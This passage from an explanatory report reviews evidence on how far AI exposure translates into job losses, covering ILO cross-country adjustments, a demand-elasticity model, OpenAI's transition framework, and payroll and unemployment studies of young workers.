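The index applies scores based on Polish tasks to every country, which assumes that a job in Poland resembles the same job elsewhere. *Global Automation Atlas* criticises both the ILO's 2023 study and the IMF's work for treating a task as equally exposed in every country. The ILO's researchers had tried to avoid this in 2023 by asking GPT-4 for separate scores for high- and low-income countries, but the two sets were so similar that the researchers used the high-income scores for all countries.

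Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler tested the assumption with surveys from 46 countries that asked workers what they do in their jobs. In poorer countries, people in highly exposed occupations did less analytical work and more manual work than their counterparts in rich countries. They then estimated how exposure relates to the tasks workers do, and used this to recalculate each country's exposure. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The standard scores therefore probably overstate exposure in poorer countries, which agrees with the survey evidence against the IMF's comparison.

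The adjustment relies partly on predicted answers. One of the two surveys, which covers mainly developing countries, asked many of its questions in a different form and had many missing answers, so the researchers used its questions about computer use to predict how much reading, creative thinking and other work each person did. The finding that people in those countries do less analytical work therefore largely restates that they use computers less. An earlier check found that such predictions correlate strongly with the survey's direct answers, so the direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is less certain.

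Workers' internet access also varies by country. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only about a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so 1.2% of workers are both exposed and online. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. Across 49 countries with 43% of the world's employment, people without internet access hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2.

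People in gradients 3 and 4 are much more likely to be online, even in poor countries. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% work in these gradients, and 72% of those have internet access. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler conclude that poor countries could face the disruption before they get much of the productivity gain. Their data mostly cover access at home or for personal use, and they used a statistical model to predict access in 18 countries, so the figures only approximate access at work. The ILO's ASEAN estimates don't adjust for internet access.

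## Why an exposed job is not a lost job

Exposure scores describe what AI could do. For jobs to be lost, employers have to adopt AI, and it has to save time in practice. The work that still needs a person also has to be too little to occupy the current staff, even after any increase in sales from lower prices.

Fewer than one-fifth of US firms use AI in any capacity, according to Census Bureau data cited in a Brookings review of research on AI and the labour market. The review adds that most studies of AI at work have found productivity gains, but that one found AI made software developers slower. Some tasks also legally require a person. *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report (Richmond, 2026), gives the example of court reporters, who have some of the highest exposure scores on certain measures. In most jurisdictions, the law still requires a person to certify each transcript.

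### How demand affects employment

If 40% of an occupation's working time is exposed and AI halves the time those tasks take, work that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 20 = 80. Labour per unit of output, k, therefore falls from 1 to 0.8. If workers used AI for only half of the exposed work, k would be 0.9.

If customers buy the same amount as before, employers need 20% fewer workers. But lower costs can mean lower prices, and lower prices can increase sales. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in step with k, the quantity sold is multiplied by k<sup>−e</sup>. Employment is labour per unit times the quantity sold, so it is multiplied by

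k × k<sup>−e</sup> = k<sup>1 − e</sup>

For k = 0.8, this gives:

| Demand elasticity | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −20% |
| 0.7 | +17% | −6.5% |
| 1 | +25% | no change |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The formula assumes that all employers save the same amount of time, and that wages, hours per worker and elasticity stay constant. It also assumes that prices fall by the full 20%, which is unlikely unless wages are the only cost, AI is free and employers pass on all the savings. If wages make up half the price, a 20% saving in labour lowers the price by only 10%. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 6% instead of rising by 12%. Employment would stay level at an elasticity of about 2.1.

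If AI can do every task without help, k is zero and the occupation has no jobs left, however much customers buy. Elastic demand would probably stop protecting jobs well before k reaches zero. With k at 0.01 and an elasticity of 1.5, employment would rise tenfold under the formula, but only if customers bought 1,000 times as much. Richmond accepts that AI could make output so cheap and abundant that it "overwhelms demand elasticity". People might still find work in other occupations, including new ones, but the formula covers only a single occupation.

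### OpenAI's transition framework

In a report OpenAI published in April 2026, Richmond calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" for predicting which jobs will face disruption soon. The report's framework also considers demand elasticity and "human necessity". A job meets the second criterion if it requires physical work, a legally accountable person, or a relationship such as that between teacher and pupil. A customer's preference for dealing with a human does not count as human necessity.

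Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, sets out the sorting rule used for Europe. Occupations with less than 50% exposure go into the group with less immediate change. For the others, the framework estimates how a 10% rise in productivity on exposed tasks would affect employment, counting both the labour saved and the extra sales. If the net effect is positive, the job "may grow with AI". If not, it will "reorganize" if it needs a person and faces higher automation risk if it doesn't. (Jobs that don't need a person but would shrink by no more than 0.5% also count as reorganising.)

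The table gives the results, with example occupations from Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*. The last two columns are for the US.

| Group | Example | US jobs | EU jobs | Work time exposed | Exposed and seen in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | data-entry keyers | 18% | 14% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | human resources specialists | 24% | 27% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
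| May grow | software developers | 12% | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | home health aides | 46% | 47% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

Richmond says that employment may decline even in the "reorganise" jobs. These jobs and those at higher automation risk together make up 42% of US jobs and 41% of EU jobs.

The growing group has a different problem, because the European rule checks whether a job needs a person only after ruling out growth. The group can therefore include jobs that don't need a person, such as travel agent. People may well buy more travel planning if it gets cheaper, but if AI can provide it directly to customers, the extra sales need not create work for travel agents.

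The two new inputs also came from AI models. GPT-5.4 classified occupations by whether they need a person and estimated how far demand would rise over two to three years if prices fell by 10%, although the report's appendix attributes the demand estimates to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Richmond describes these estimates as largely consistent with published research, but the comparison is loose. The model's elasticities for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, while the study Richmond cites found 0.72 in Wisconsin. Richmond calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework. Errors in it matter most near 1, where a small change can turn predicted losses into gains. The median estimate for European occupations is about 0.7.

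The exposure scores come from the 2023 OpenAI study, so the framework can understate what current models do. OpenAI also sells the technology and has an interest in showing that exposure seldom means job loss, which is a reason to check the assumptions. The report still puts about two-fifths of jobs in groups where employment may shrink.

Differences between EU countries reflect their mix of broad occupation groups, not their laws or their use of AI. The share of jobs with less immediate change ranges from 25% in Luxembourg to 59% in Romania. Richmond did not check the European results against European usage data.

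### The gap between use and capability

OpenAI measured use by matching work-related conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025 to occupational tasks. In the jobs at higher automation risk, 90.0% of work time is exposed, but only 23.8% is both exposed and appears in the ChatGPT conversations. Richmond calls this gap a "capability overhang".

OpenAI counts a task as fully used if its share of ChatGPT conversations matches its share of US working time, so these percentages don't measure the share of working hours that people spend with ChatGPT. OpenAI also doesn't know the users' occupations, although Axios presented the results as showing what workers in the riskiest jobs do. The data leave out other companies' models, so they probably miss a good deal of AI use.

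Richmond argues that the framework is supported by use being about three times as high in jobs at higher automation risk as in those with less immediate change. Exposure alone predicts most of that difference. Use divided by exposure is nearly the same in both groups, at 26% in the first and 23% in the second. The usage data are therefore weak evidence that human necessity and elasticity improve on exposure scores.

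Unemployment hasn't yet risen more in the framework's three more exposed groups. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of them and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change. But OpenAI assigned unemployed people to a group by their most recent occupation, so the figures leave out anyone still looking for a first job.

### Young workers in US payroll data

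The strongest evidence of a problem concerns people early in their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their beta scores from GPT-4.

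Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so the researchers found no widespread displacement.

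Earlier versions of the paper reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

The gap comes mainly from less hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and this link was weaker for older workers. Where people used it more to assist their own work, employment was generally flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI could be causing the gap, but they call their results descriptive, not causal.

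Rising interest rates are one of several other possible explanations. Rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and could have reduced hiring in the same jobs. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates still left an 18-percentage-point difference in growth between the most and least exposed groups. However, the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods industries, so they may not capture the effect on office work.

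Remote work may also have made employers less willing to train beginners. Controlling for remote work reduced the difference to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work played a larger role, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the payroll data. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations changed little.

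Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that formal schooling teaches. If so, controlling for education removes some of the effect they want to measure. We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

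The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey. The survey result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the main sample leaves out new firms, where some of the missing jobs could have appeared. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) estimated that job gains at new workplaces were higher in industries where AI is suited to the tasks of starting a business. The difference was 5.69% of 2019 employment, but with a standard error of 5.72 it could easily be zero.

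Some studies compare firms by their adoption of AI instead of comparing occupations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) cites résumé data on firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. This comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of AI itself, but firms that adopted AI early may have differed from others in ways that also affected junior hiring.

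### Decline before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in the more exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release in November of that year. They estimated the risk for 22 broad occupation groups, using monthly US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. If language models had caused the rise, most of it should have come after the release.

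The gap in risk between more and less exposed occupations closely followed the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found no additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release. Without that adjustment, they would have found a large one. They first released the paper in January 2026 and revised it in October.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment trends in more and less exposed jobs differed before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic and then weakened. By November 2022 it was back to about its 2018–2019 level relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen about 17 points below that. A return to normal after the pandemic would not explain a fall below the old level, and interest rates have fallen for part of the time since.

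The two studies also measure different things. Unemployment claims mostly cover people who have lost jobs, while the payroll study finds that employers are hiring fewer beginners. To cover new graduates, Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT was released. But the profiles record job starts only to December 2024, so they can't explain why the gap in the payroll data widened further during 2025 and 2026. Most plausibly, something other than AI started the decline and AI may have added to it later.

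Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose work Brookings summarises, found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations than in others. But they dated the start of the fall to 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and considered rising interest rates a better explanation.

### Evidence from adopters and other exposure scores

Humlum and Vestergaard used OpenAI's exposure scores to choose occupations for a study of who uses chatbots across Danish firms. Frank and colleagues report that a second wave of Danish survey and administrative data showed near-universal use in workplaces that supported it, but no measurable effect on earnings. The difference in wages between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a large early effect on people in work, but weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired.

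Richmond cites a European Central Bank analysis of a 2025 survey, which found that European firms using AI were not, on average, reducing employment relative to other firms, and that intensive users were more likely to be hiring. An industry could still lose jobs overall, because a firm that uses AI to lower its prices can grow by taking customers from its rivals.

Results can also depend on the choice of exposure score. According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee used the Current Population Survey, the main US survey of employment, and found lower employment and higher unemployment in highly exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the same survey with other scores and found, according to Brookings, that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations.

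Combining exposure scores may help predict unemployment risk. In an earlier paper from 2025, Frank and colleagues found that no single score predicted this risk well, and that some scores ranked occupations in opposite ways. Lund and colleagues report that a weighted combination of established scores explained 29.8% of the variation in risk between occupations. Adding it to education, skills and region raised the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%. The combination includes scores for older kinds of automation, so better prediction doesn't show that language models caused the unemployment.

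### How the IMF and the ILO read the evidence

In October 2026, Georgieva wrote that it was too early to predict the effect on employment and that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". In the same article, she cited IMF research that found employer demand in the Asia-Pacific region had fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations, while demand for workers who can use AI was growing. Both statements can be true because employers can recruit less without dismissing anyone, in which case total employment changes slowly. "No apparent impact" fits the US figures for all workers much better than those for workers aged 22 to 25.

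The ILO's August 2026 report on youth employment put global youth unemployment at 12.4% in 2025, or 67 million people. The ILO attributed this to slower growth, weaker job creation, geopolitical tensions and technological change, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World youth unemployment rate rose last year*. Employers also increasingly ask entry-level applicants for experience. Altiorem's summary of the report, *Global employment trends for youth 2026*, adds that in AI-exposed occupations more than half of newly required skills are usually associated with experienced workers.

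The ILO estimates that 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the categories most exposed to AI. The share is 14.3% in high-income countries and 0.9% in low-income ones. HCAMag's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* reports that if a tenth of these jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young workers would become unemployed, change jobs or leave the labour force. The tenth is an assumption to illustrate scale, not an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated or will eliminate.
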